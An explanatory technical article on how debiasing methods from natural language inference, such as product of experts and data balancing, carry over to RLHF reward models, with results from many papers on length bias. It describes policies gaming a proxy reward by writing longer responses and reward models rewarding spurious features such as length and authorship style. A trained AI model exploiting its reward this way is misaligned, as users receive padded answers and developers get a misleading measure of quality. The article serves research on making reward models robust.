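# How debiasing a reward model differs from debiasing a classifier

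## What does debiasing mean for a classifier and for a reward model?

Debiasing a model means training it to rely less on features that happen to predict the right answer in its training data. For example, a classifier that calls every sentence containing "not" a contradiction may be right most of the time on its training data without having learned what a contradiction is. Between about 2018 and 2023, researchers developed a family of debiasing methods on one task, natural language inference (NLI). They have since applied those methods to reward models, which score the answers of a language model in training. Both kinds of model can give a simple property of the input, such as its length, more weight than it deserves. Such a property is called a biasing feature. But people use the finished classifier and the finished reward model differently, and that affects what it takes to fix the bias.

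### Two shortcuts in natural language inference

An NLI classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The example comes from the instructions for SNLI, a training set of about 550,000 such pairs. For SNLI and its more varied successor MultiNLI (MNLI), crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

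The workers fell into easy habits, such as negating the premise to write a contradiction, or adding a purpose it didn't mention to write a neutral hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It couldn't have been doing inference without the premises, yet it correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of MultiNLI's main test set. Always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. One cue was length, since half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Full NLI models, which did see the premise, relied on the same cues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 72.7% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.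 *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on pairs written by language models.

Another shortcut is to guess entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This word-overlap rule works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but it fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model loses very little training accuracy by adopting it. To test whether models had adopted it, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in all of them, but the premise entails the hypothesis in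 only half. Four models, including BERT (then a state-of-the-art language model), labeled nearly every pair as entailment. Their accuracy was almost perfect on the entailed half and mostly below 10% on the other half, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

### The product of experts

One fix is to change the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training set, most of the models did very well on HANS. But this approach requires someone to write counterexamples for each shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposed a method that leaves the data unchanged.

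It starts with a model that is bad on purpose. This bias-only model sees the biasing feature and nothing else. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a small linear classifier with five inputs, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For every training pair it outputs three probabilities, one per label; call them b. The main model reads both sentences in full and outputs three probabilities of its own, p. For each label one adds the logarithms of the two probabilities, then rescales so that the three results sum to one:

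combined prediction = softmax(log p + log b)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which is why the method is called "product of experts". Training minimizes the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label, but updates only the main model and keeps the bias-only model frozen. After training, the main model is used alone.

To see why this helps, suppose the words overlap completely, and the bias-only model gives 0.8 to entailment and 0.1 to each of the other labels. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives a third to each, so the normalised product is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is already low (0.22, against 1.10 for the main model alone), and there is little left to learn from this pair. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is 2.30, and the main model has to favour contradiction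 over entailment by eight to one before the product rates them equally likely. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs on which overlap misleads. It has little reason to learn the overlap rule, because the bias-only model already supplies it.

The multiplication has a justification in Bayes' rule, under an assumption. Split the input into the biasing feature and everything else, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. Then the probability of a label given the whole input is proportional to

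P(label | everything else) × P(label | biasing feature) / P(label)

The bias-only model fills the second place, which pushes the main model towards the first, the part one actually wants. (The division by P(label) drops out when the labels are equally common, as they roughly are in MNLI.)

The independence assumption often fails, and the method can then overcorrect. Clark and colleagues added one token to the hypothesis that usually indicated the label, and a second that showed when the first was random. On pairs where the first token was random, the trained main model assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. The main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's expected error, and it kept doing so after the bias-only model was removed. A variant called the learned-mixin, in which the main model also learns how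 much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, avoided this problem on the same data.

Two related methods are common. Reweighting keeps the ordinary loss but multiplies each example's contribution by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. In the example above, the entailed pair would count for 0.2 and the contradictory pair for 0.9. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) uses residual fitting, which trains the main model on what a biased classifier leaves unexplained by adding the two models' scores before computing the loss. With the standard classification loss, this is equivalent to the product of experts. A pair contributes the same gradient as in ordinary training if the biased classifier gives every label equal probability, and no gradient if the classifier is certain of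 the correct label. The main model would therefore learn nothing if the bias fully revealed every label in the training set.

### How researchers measured success

Debiased classifiers were tested on both the original test set, which comes from the same source as the training data, and a fixed challenge set such as HANS, where the shortcut fails. A good method raised accuracy on the challenge set without lowering it much on the original. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. The gain on HANS was real but modest, given that a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% there. Plain reweighting did slightly better than the product of experts on both sets (69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI), and results varied a lot from run to run.

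Later work criticized both halves of the protocol. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) objected to the drop in accuracy on the original test set. Their method still learns from every example but trains the model to be less confident on those a biased model finds easy. It raised BERT from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested more challenge sets and found that the benefit generalized poorly. Their product of experts against word overlap raised BERT from 63.8% to 71.0% on HANS but lowered it from 73.9% to 70.1% on a set that targets hypothesis-only cues.

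People still use these methods on NLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) reports that a small model's accuracy on SNLI barely changed (89.3% to 89.1%) while its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The evidence is thin because the method is really a form of reweighting, Mathew did not test on HANS, and the plot of results against debiasing strength is simulated. The agreement figure is also hard to interpret. A flawless classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as that model is right, but the paper gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. If 45.8% is correct, the debiased model's agreement is close to a flawless classifier's. The 57.7% figure can't hold on the same test set, because two models that are right on 89.1% and 57.7%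 of the pairs must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of them, which is more than the reported 45.00%.

### What a reward model is for

Unlike NLI problems, most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers train on comparisons instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how a person or another AI model sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The reward model learns from many such pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r of a response to a prompt.

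To get from scores to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has some positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as e to the power of a score, and that share depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

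If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. If one leads by two points, its probability is 88%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the judge's actual choice, so it is 0.69 for a tie and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

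The reward model then serves as the target for training another model, the policy, which is the language model that will eventually talk to users. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard objective, which the policy's training maximizes:

average score of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from it, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If β is 0.5 and one response scores a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 7.4, whether the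 extra point came from a better argument or from more words.

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, they draw N responses to a prompt from a language model, score each with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. They can show that response to the user directly, or collect the top responses to many prompts and fine-tune the language model on them, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

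In either case the procedure optimizes the proxy reward, the number that the reward model outputs, in the hope of raising the true reward, the quality that the number is supposed to measure. Length is the standard example of the two diverging. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions with human preferences, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. To measure how much of the gain in reward was not due to length, they sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is uncertain because few of the answers from before and after training were of similar length, but with a stronger KL penalty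 the share was still just 15%. It was 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

Debiasing a reward model means weakening the link between its scores and a feature such as length. The usual check resembles the NLI protocol. It uses a fixed set of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution, to measure how closely the scores still follow length and how often the reward model picks the response that the judges preferred. But the scores that ultimately matter are those for the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the policy writes after training against the reward model.

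Debiasing a reward model differs from debiasing an NLI classifier in four ways. A preference label compares two responses, so a bias-only model has to predict which one wins instead of predicting a class. A negation word is either present or absent, but length can grow one token at a time, so even a small remaining length bias keeps rewarding longer responses. Longer responses are sometimes better because of their extra content, so making the score entirely independent of length would overcorrect. Finally, a policy keeps changing its responses toward whatever the reward model still overvalues, whereas the HANS test set is fixed.

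## What happened when NLI methods were tried on reward models?

In 2023, two research groups used methods from NLI to reduce length bias in reward models. One trained a product of experts, and the other changed the training data. Both shortened some policies' responses, but the benefit varied a lot between datasets. Later tests of the same methods gave mixed results. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also poorly predicted the quality of the policy trained on it.

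### A product of experts against length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a bias-only model with 560 million. Their bias-only model received the whole text, whereas Clark and colleagues' received only a few hand-made features. To make the text hard to understand, Shen and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent each token, which blurs what the words mean but not how many there are. They also gave the bias-only model a higher learning rate, on the theory that small models with high learning rates learn simple patterns. As in NLI, they kept only the main model after training.

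Shen and colleagues also departed from the NLI method by training both models at once. Their loss depends only on the combined prediction, so it doesn't specify which model should learn about length. Only the bias-only model's handicaps encourage that model, rather than the main one, to learn it.

Shen and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The preference data was HH, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies. Debiasing reduced response length most for Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its responses averaged 513 in length before PPO, 689 after PPO on an ordinary reward model, and 586 after PPO on the debiased one. (The paper doesn't give the unit. It may not be tokens, since the PPO settings capped responses at 512 tokens.) Across three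 policies and two sets of prompts, PPO added 51% to 70% less length with the debiased reward model than with the ordinary one, though for two of the policies ordinary PPO had lengthened responses by only 2% to 9%. Human annotators gave the debiased Alpaca policy a 57% win rate against the ordinary one, counting ties as half, on what Shen and colleagues describe as a limited number of samples.

The debiased reward model still favoured length. For Alpaca, the rank correlation between score and length on HH test data fell only from 0.179 to 0.135. In the two open models Alpaca and BLOOMZ, a higher correlation in the ordinary reward model did not lead to longer responses after PPO. Alpaca's correlation was 0.179 and its responses grew by a third, while BLOOMZ's was 0.387 and its responses grew by only 2%.

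A control experiment gives a more direct sign of residual bias. Shen and colleagues also trained an Alpaca policy on the bias-only model alone, and its responses reached a length of 684, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model. They then scored every policy with several reward models. A debiased reward model based on LLaMA gave the biased policy 2.93 on HH prompts and the debiased policy 2.85. The gap was wider on the second set of prompts, at 3.85 against 3.43. A separate reward model based on GPT-J scored the biased policy lower than even the model from which training started. If the GPT-J scores are more accurate, the debiased reward model still overvalued the kind of response it was supposed to stop rewarding.

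### What did the bias-only model learn?

The method assumes that the bias-only model learns little besides length, but the reported accuracies make this doubtful. With BLOOMZ, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred response in 66.9% of HH test pairs. In the table's two variants of the method, the main model scored 67.1% and 67.5%, and the bias-only model scored 66.7% and 66.6%. The variants' labels, "w/o PoE" and "w/o Input Noise", are ambiguous. Without a product of experts there would be no bias-only model to report, so "w/o" may be a mistake for "with". Either way, the main model's accuracy differed from the ordinary model's by less than one point.

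Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the preferred response is the longer one in 58% of test pairs from a dataset derived from HH. The bias-only model's 66.7% accuracy is almost nine points better than always choosing the longer response would achieve, and within a point of the main model's accuracy, so it had probably learned a good deal about quality too. A bias-only model this good could cause overcorrection by weakening the main model's training signal for quality. However, the main model's accuracy didn't fall, which suggests that the two models learned much the same things instead of each learning a different part of the task.

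A second table, which lists accuracy by model size, complicates this. In that table, a bias-only model with 560 million parameters scores 56.4%, and one with 7.1 billion scores 66.7%. If the small model really scored 56.4%, it could have been detecting little more than length. The paper doesn't reconcile the two tables.

### Later tests of the same method

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used the product of experts as a baseline for their own method. They trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Compared with an ordinary reward model, the product of experts made almost no difference for one policy (63.1 against 63.3) and helped the other slightly (57.9 against 56.9). It did worse for both (11.4% against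 13.2%, and 3.3% against 3.9%) on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and can correct the win rate for length. A method that only removed length bias shouldn't lower a win rate already corrected for length. However, Li and colleagues may have tested a variant, because they describe the method as adding a second output to one reward model, while Shen and colleagues trained two separate models.

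Mathematics provides a cleaner test because solutions can be checked against an answer key instead of by a judge. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the product of experts on reward models that score each step of a solution, drawing 16 solutions per problem and keeping the one with the best score. The chosen solutions became shorter for all three policies. Accuracy rose for one policy, from 57.9% to 59.2%, and fell for the other two, from 48.2% to 46.3% and from 44.8% to 43.9%. In this setting, the product of experts had no clear advantage over the much cruder method of subtracting a small penalty for each token, which also shortened the solutions and kept accuracy within 0.3 points of the original for every policy.

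### Three changes to the training data

Singhal and colleagues, whose WebGPT results appeared in the previous section, tried to fix the data instead. Besides WebGPT, they used about 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD, a set of 40,000 synthetic pairs whose worse responses came from, for example, telling a language model to be unhelpful. The longer response was the preferred one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

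Their first method, balancing, discards pairs until length no longer predicts which response is preferred. Suppose the preferred response is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200. Balancing drops 100 of the 300 to make the counts equal, and it equalizes the counts for every other size of length difference too.

Random pairing adds 25% more data. In each new pair, the winner is a response that lost its original comparison, and the loser is a good response to a different prompt. The reward model can rank these pairs correctly by scoring on-topic responses higher, but not by favouring length.

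The third method removes easy examples. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for several epochs, recorded how confidently it ranked each pair, and trained a new one on the roughly half of the pairs ranked with low confidence. The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers, where easy examples are often ones a model can solve with a shortcut.

The table gives their results. They measured the correlation between score and length across eight responses to the same prompt. For the win rates, language models that imitate human annotators compared each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model. Before PPO, responses averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack and 59 on RLCD.

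| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Unchanged | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| WebGPT | Random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Easy examples removed | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack | Unchanged | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
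| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Random pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack | Easy examples removed | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD | Unchanged | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Random pairs added | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Easy examples removed | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing had a different outcome on each dataset. It worked on Stack, where responses became shorter than before PPO and the judges still preferred them to the ordinary policy's much longer ones. Judges of this kind may favour length themselves, so the shorter policy's win is more convincing. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left a reward model that was barely more accurate than chance and worse than always choosing the longer response, which suggests that the unbalanced model had learned little besides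 length.

On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, although length no longer predicted the winner in the training pairs. One possible reason is that the reward model learned to reward something that usually comes with length, such as detail. Li and colleagues similarly found that an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a separate benchmark, even though the preferred responses in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Balancing is still used, sometimes with a second safeguard. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines it with an explicit length penalty in the reward model's loss.

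Removing easy examples never raised the win rate, and it lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The confidence records suggest that this is because the reward model could learn little from most of the remaining pairs. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs throughout training. Where it was confident, it was usually following length, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong. In an NLI dataset, by contrast, removing the easy examples can leave many clear examples that contradict the shortcut.

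Singhal and colleagues also tried changing PPO instead of the reward model, for instance with a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty or a cap on long outputs. Responses were often much shorter than with ordinary PPO, but they were still longer than before training. Penalizing length or leaving out long responses often stopped the reward from rising at all. They concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem.

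### A reward that measures only length

How much did the ordinary reward models contribute beyond a preference for length? Singhal and colleagues attributed 73% of PPO's gain in reward on RLCD to length, compared with 98% on WebGPT. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a response says:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when a response is the target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, and falls as responses get longer or shorter. On WebGPT, the simulated judges preferred the policy trained on this reward to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO on the learned reward model. The length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one on Stack (59% to 58%) and RLCD (64% to 63%).

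The judges didn't simply prefer longer answers. The length-only policy on WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary PPO policy. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens, but the win rate was 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length-only policy averaged 167 tokens and had a win rate of 53%. They think the penalty makes the policy reach the target length by being more descriptive, because padding and repetition would take it far from the reference policy. If they are right, a reward for length alone can produce somewhat better answers, so beating the starting model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything deeper.

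### Accuracy was a poor guide to the policy

In NLI, accuracy on a good test set more or less measures what matters about a debiased classifier. For reward models it's an indirect measure, and in these trials it was often misleading. Balancing lowered accuracy on Stack by eight points but produced a better policy. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the balancing experiment on WebGPT with a different base model, and accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%. But the policy's responses shrank to 125 tokens, from 198 before PPO, and in comparisons judged by GPT-4o it won 25% and lost 45% against the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection.

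Part of the trouble is that the test pairs have the same bias as the training pairs. If the longer response is preferred in 58% of pairs, a reward model that stops relying on length will get some pairs wrong that length alone would have gotten right, even if it judges everything else better. Zhao and colleagues make this argument about their own method, which lost accuracy on pairs where the longer response was preferred and gained on the rest. NLI researchers had the same problem and built challenge sets such as HANS to get around it.

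A test set without the tilt wouldn't explain everything, though. On RLCD, random pairing left the reward model's accuracy at 80% and cut its correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43, so it was at least as good as before by both measures. But the policy trained on it wrote longer responses than the ordinary policy (112 tokens against 94) and won only 44% of comparisons. On WebGPT, removing easy examples barely changed the correlation, yet responses shrank from 230 tokens to 141.

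## What changes when each label compares two responses?

Accuracy predicted the policy so badly partly because a comparison gives little information about the scores themselves. It shows which of two scores should be higher and, over many pairs, roughly by how much. Different reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well, or rank them equally accurately, and still train different policies. Pairwise labels also change what can count as a bias and how a product of experts handles it.

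### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and both scores belong to responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model adds three points to every answer to a maths question and takes five points off every poem. Write the adjustment for prompt x as s(x). It cancels:

[r(x, A) + s(x)] − [r(x, B) + s(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Preferences therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which rules out one kind of shortcut. If some premises in an NLI dataset were mostly paired with contradictions, a classifier could learn to guess the label from the premise. A Bradley-Terry reward model can't predict which response is preferred from the prompt alone, whatever the data. The prompt matters only in combination with the response, as when code is preferred to prose because the user asked for code.

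The shift doesn't affect the ideal policy either, because that policy rescales its probabilities for each prompt separately. But it can distort measurements of bias. If a reward model scores all essays high, and essays are long, its scores will correlate with length across the dataset even if length never decides a comparison. Lamparth and colleagues define a measure of linear reliance that has this weakness, and they give a corrected version that prompt-only shifts can't change. Singhal and colleagues had avoided the problem by correlating scores with length among responses to the same prompt.

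Another ambiguity is harder to remove. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) separates what makes a response good for its prompt from context-free artifacts, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. It shows that if quality and an artifact are perfectly correlated in the training pairs, a reward for quality, a reward for the artifact and any mixture of the two fit equally well. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The correlation in real data is imperfect, but the stronger it is, the weaker the evidence for telling the two apart.

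### A bias has to be a difference

Swapping the two responses flips both the correct label and the Bradley-Terry prediction, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). A reward model therefore has no common class to favour when it is uncertain. In NLI, the Bayes' rule argument for the product of experts required dividing by P(label). That correction drops out here because the labels are "A wins" and "B wins", and which response is called A is arbitrary.

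The exception is a pairwise ranking model, which reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. It can learn to prefer whichever response comes first. Liu and colleagues use such a model and randomly swap the order of the two responses within training pairs to prevent this.

A feature can bias a comparison only if the two responses differ in it. When both responses are 300 words long, length has no effect on the predicted winner, however strongly the reward model favors length. So collecting equal numbers of long and short responses doesn't help if the longer one still wins most of the pairs. The data should instead be balanced by how much longer or shorter the chosen response is than the rejected one, as in Singhal and colleagues' method.

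### The product of experts becomes a sum of two rewards

Let u be the main model's score for A minus its score for B, and let v be the same difference for the bias-only model. The main model gives A odds of e^u to 1, and the bias-only model gives A odds of e^v to 1. Multiplying the two predictions and rescaling them to sum to one multiplies the odds, which adds the exponents:

σ(u)σ(v) / [σ(u)σ(v) + σ(−u)σ(−v)] = σ(u + v)

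The product of two preference models is thus a single preference model whose reward is the sum of the two rewards. (ODIN, a later method, also splits the reward into a quality part and a length part.)

Each pair's gradient on the main model is weighted by the probability that the combined model assigns to the rejected response being better. An untrained main model has u = 0, so in ordinary training every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With a bias-only model added, the starting weight is 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, if that model favours the chosen response by two points, and 0.88 if it favours the rejected response by the same margin.

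If the bias-only model favours the longer response by two points in each of 100 pairs, and the longer response wins 88 of them, those 88 pairs push the main model towards length with a total weight of 88 × 0.12, or about 10.5. The other 12 push it away from length with a total weight of 12 × 0.88, which is also about 10.5. These effects cancel, so the main model learns nothing about length from these pairs. This requires the bias-only model to be well calibrated. If it favoured the longer response by three points while the longer response still won only 88 times, the totals would be about 4 and 11, and the main model would learn to penalize length.

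Even a well-calibrated bias-only model can cause the main model to penalize length. Suppose the judges care only about quality, and their reward is 0.4 times quality. Suppose also that better responses tend to be longer, so that the differences in quality and length have a correlation of 0.5 when each is scaled to a mean square of 1. A bias-only model that uses only length will learn a weight of about 0.2 on it, because longer responses win more often. With enough data and a flexible main model, the two models' rewards must add up to the judges' reward. The main model therefore ends up with a weight of 0.4 on quality and about −0.2 on length, and it keeps the length penalty after the bias-only model is removed.

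In that limit, the product of experts is equivalent to training an ordinary reward model and subtracting the bias-only reward from it. Its lack of a clear advantage over a simple per-token penalty in the maths experiments of Zheng and colleagues is therefore less surprising. The penalty is right only if the independence assumption from NLI holds, which here means that once we know which response won, the difference in length carries no information about the difference in content.

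The joint training of Shen and colleagues did not determine which model would learn about length. Subtracting any function of the response from one reward and adding it to the other leaves the sum of the rewards and the loss unchanged.

### Ranking accuracy ignores the scale of the scores

People use a classifier for the labels it chooses. Multiplying all of an NLI classifier's raw scores by ten would make it much more confident, but it would choose the same labels, so its accuracy would stay the same. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten doesn't change its ranking accuracy either, but it does change the policy trained on them.

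In the formula for the ideal policy, replacing r with c × r changes e^(r/β) to e^(cr/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by c. When β is 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies a response's relative probability by 7.4. Doubling the scores raises that factor to 55, and halving them lowers it to 2.7. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

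Debiasing often also changes the scale of the scores. The WebGPT reward model of Singhal and colleagues had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Subtracting the straight-line effect of length from such scores would reduce their standard deviation to √(1 − 0.72²), or about 69%, of the original. Training with the same β would then be a bit like training on the original scores with β about 1.4 times as large. The policy would stay closer to the reference policy, whose responses are usually shorter. Some of the reduction in length might therefore come from weaker optimization instead of a less biased reward, since Singhal and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty alone often shortened responses.

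A fair comparison would either rescale the debiased scores or use policies that have moved equally far from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe a version of the subtraction that corrects for scale. Best-of-N selection isn't affected by scale, because it depends only on which response scores highest.

### Can a reward model do without the prompt?

The counterpart of the hypothesis-only test is a reward model that is given two responses without the prompt. If it ranks many more than half of the pairs correctly, the responses alone contain much of the information needed to predict which one is preferred.

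The result would be harder to interpret than in NLI, though. A hypothesis alone can't show whether a premise entails it, so nearly all of a hypothesis-only model's accuracy above chance comes from artifacts. A response that is clear, polite and free of obvious errors is often better than one that isn't, whatever the user asked, so a response-only reward model would pick up these real signs of quality along with length and formatting.

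A related test deletes the prompt from a trained reward model's input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models for mathematics, which had learned from solutions marked correct or incorrect rather than from comparisons. They drew 16 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without a reward model and 66.5% with one. It was still 66.1% when they deleted the question from the reward model's input, so most of the gain remained.

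That is less damning than it sounds, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and the task, so a reader could often check it without seeing the question. The reward model also used the question when it was present. Changing the numbers in the question shifted the scores more than deleting the question did, as one would expect from a model that checks whether question and solution match.

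Context can also strongly affect a reward model's choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter open reward model on 291 comparisons of chatbot responses in which people had a clear preference. People chose the response based on stored memories of the user 45.0% of the time. The reward model chose it 81.1% of the time when it could see the memories and 19.6% when it couldn't, but its accuracy was higher without them (58.8% against 52.9%). The model clearly used the context but used it badly, so a large drop in how often a model chooses the context-based response once the context is deleted doesn't prove that the model judges well.

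Liu and colleagues suggest showing the reward model a pair of responses with a prompt from a different example, instead of deleting the prompt. If the model still strongly prefers the same response, the preference can't come from how well that response answers the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) similarly splits the reward itself into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, and uses the prompt-free part to decide which training pairs to prioritize.

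### Recognizing who wrote the response

A reward model can learn from the response alone which language model wrote it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* using PRISM, a set of about 58,000 human comparisons of responses from 21 models. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model separately on each of 25 overlapping samples of the data, so that each pair of responses was in the training set 20 times and out of it five times. For every pair, they compared the probability the reward model gave to the human's choice when the pair was in the training set and when it was not. A large gap means the reward model got the pair right only by memorizing it.

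They then trained a small network to predict these probabilities from properties of the responses. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which models had written the two responses. The reward model had learned to score some models' style higher. When people rejected a response from one of those models, the reward model did much worse on that pair if it hadn't trained on it, but only moderately worse if it had, because it had memorized these exceptions. It also scored longer responses higher on new pairs, and had to memorize the pairs in which people chose a very short one.

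As Verhoeven and colleagues stress, these are associations, and they don't show what the reward model computes internally. Authorship also gives some information about quality. The models that the reward model favoured tended to be the ones people favoured, and stronger models write better answers on average. But a reward model that relies on a familiar style will score answers less accurately when a policy's style is new, or when a weak answer is written in a strong model's style.

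Authorship also cancels when the same model wrote both responses, because a preference for a particular model can't favor either one. This is the case in later turns of PRISM conversations and throughout the second dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues used. In PRISM, the reward model did noticeably worse on these pairs, especially in training.

A reward model may get some of its preferences from the language model it was built on rather than from the comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models lean slightly towards responses from their own base model, even after accounting for the source of their training data. A bias-only model that learns to predict human choices might miss this preference, because those choices don't necessarily reflect it.

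### Where reliance on a spurious feature comes from

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out when pairwise training puts weight on a spurious feature, meaning one that has no effect on quality. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and fits that reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the simple policies in their theory, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so the result also applies to a linear reward model.

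Take one feature for quality and one for length, and let q and l be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in each. If the score differences are small enough to treat the logistic function as a straight line, the solution for unlimited data gives length a weight proportional to

E[q²] × E[l] − E[q × l] × E[q]

where E is the average over training pairs. There are two sources of reliance. One is a mean bias: chosen responses are longer on average, so E[l] isn't zero. The other is leakage: length and quality differences are correlated, so E[q × l] isn't zero, and some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on length. Moya and colleagues prove that if either is present, the weight on the spurious feature is "generically" not zero, and more data from the same source won't remove it.

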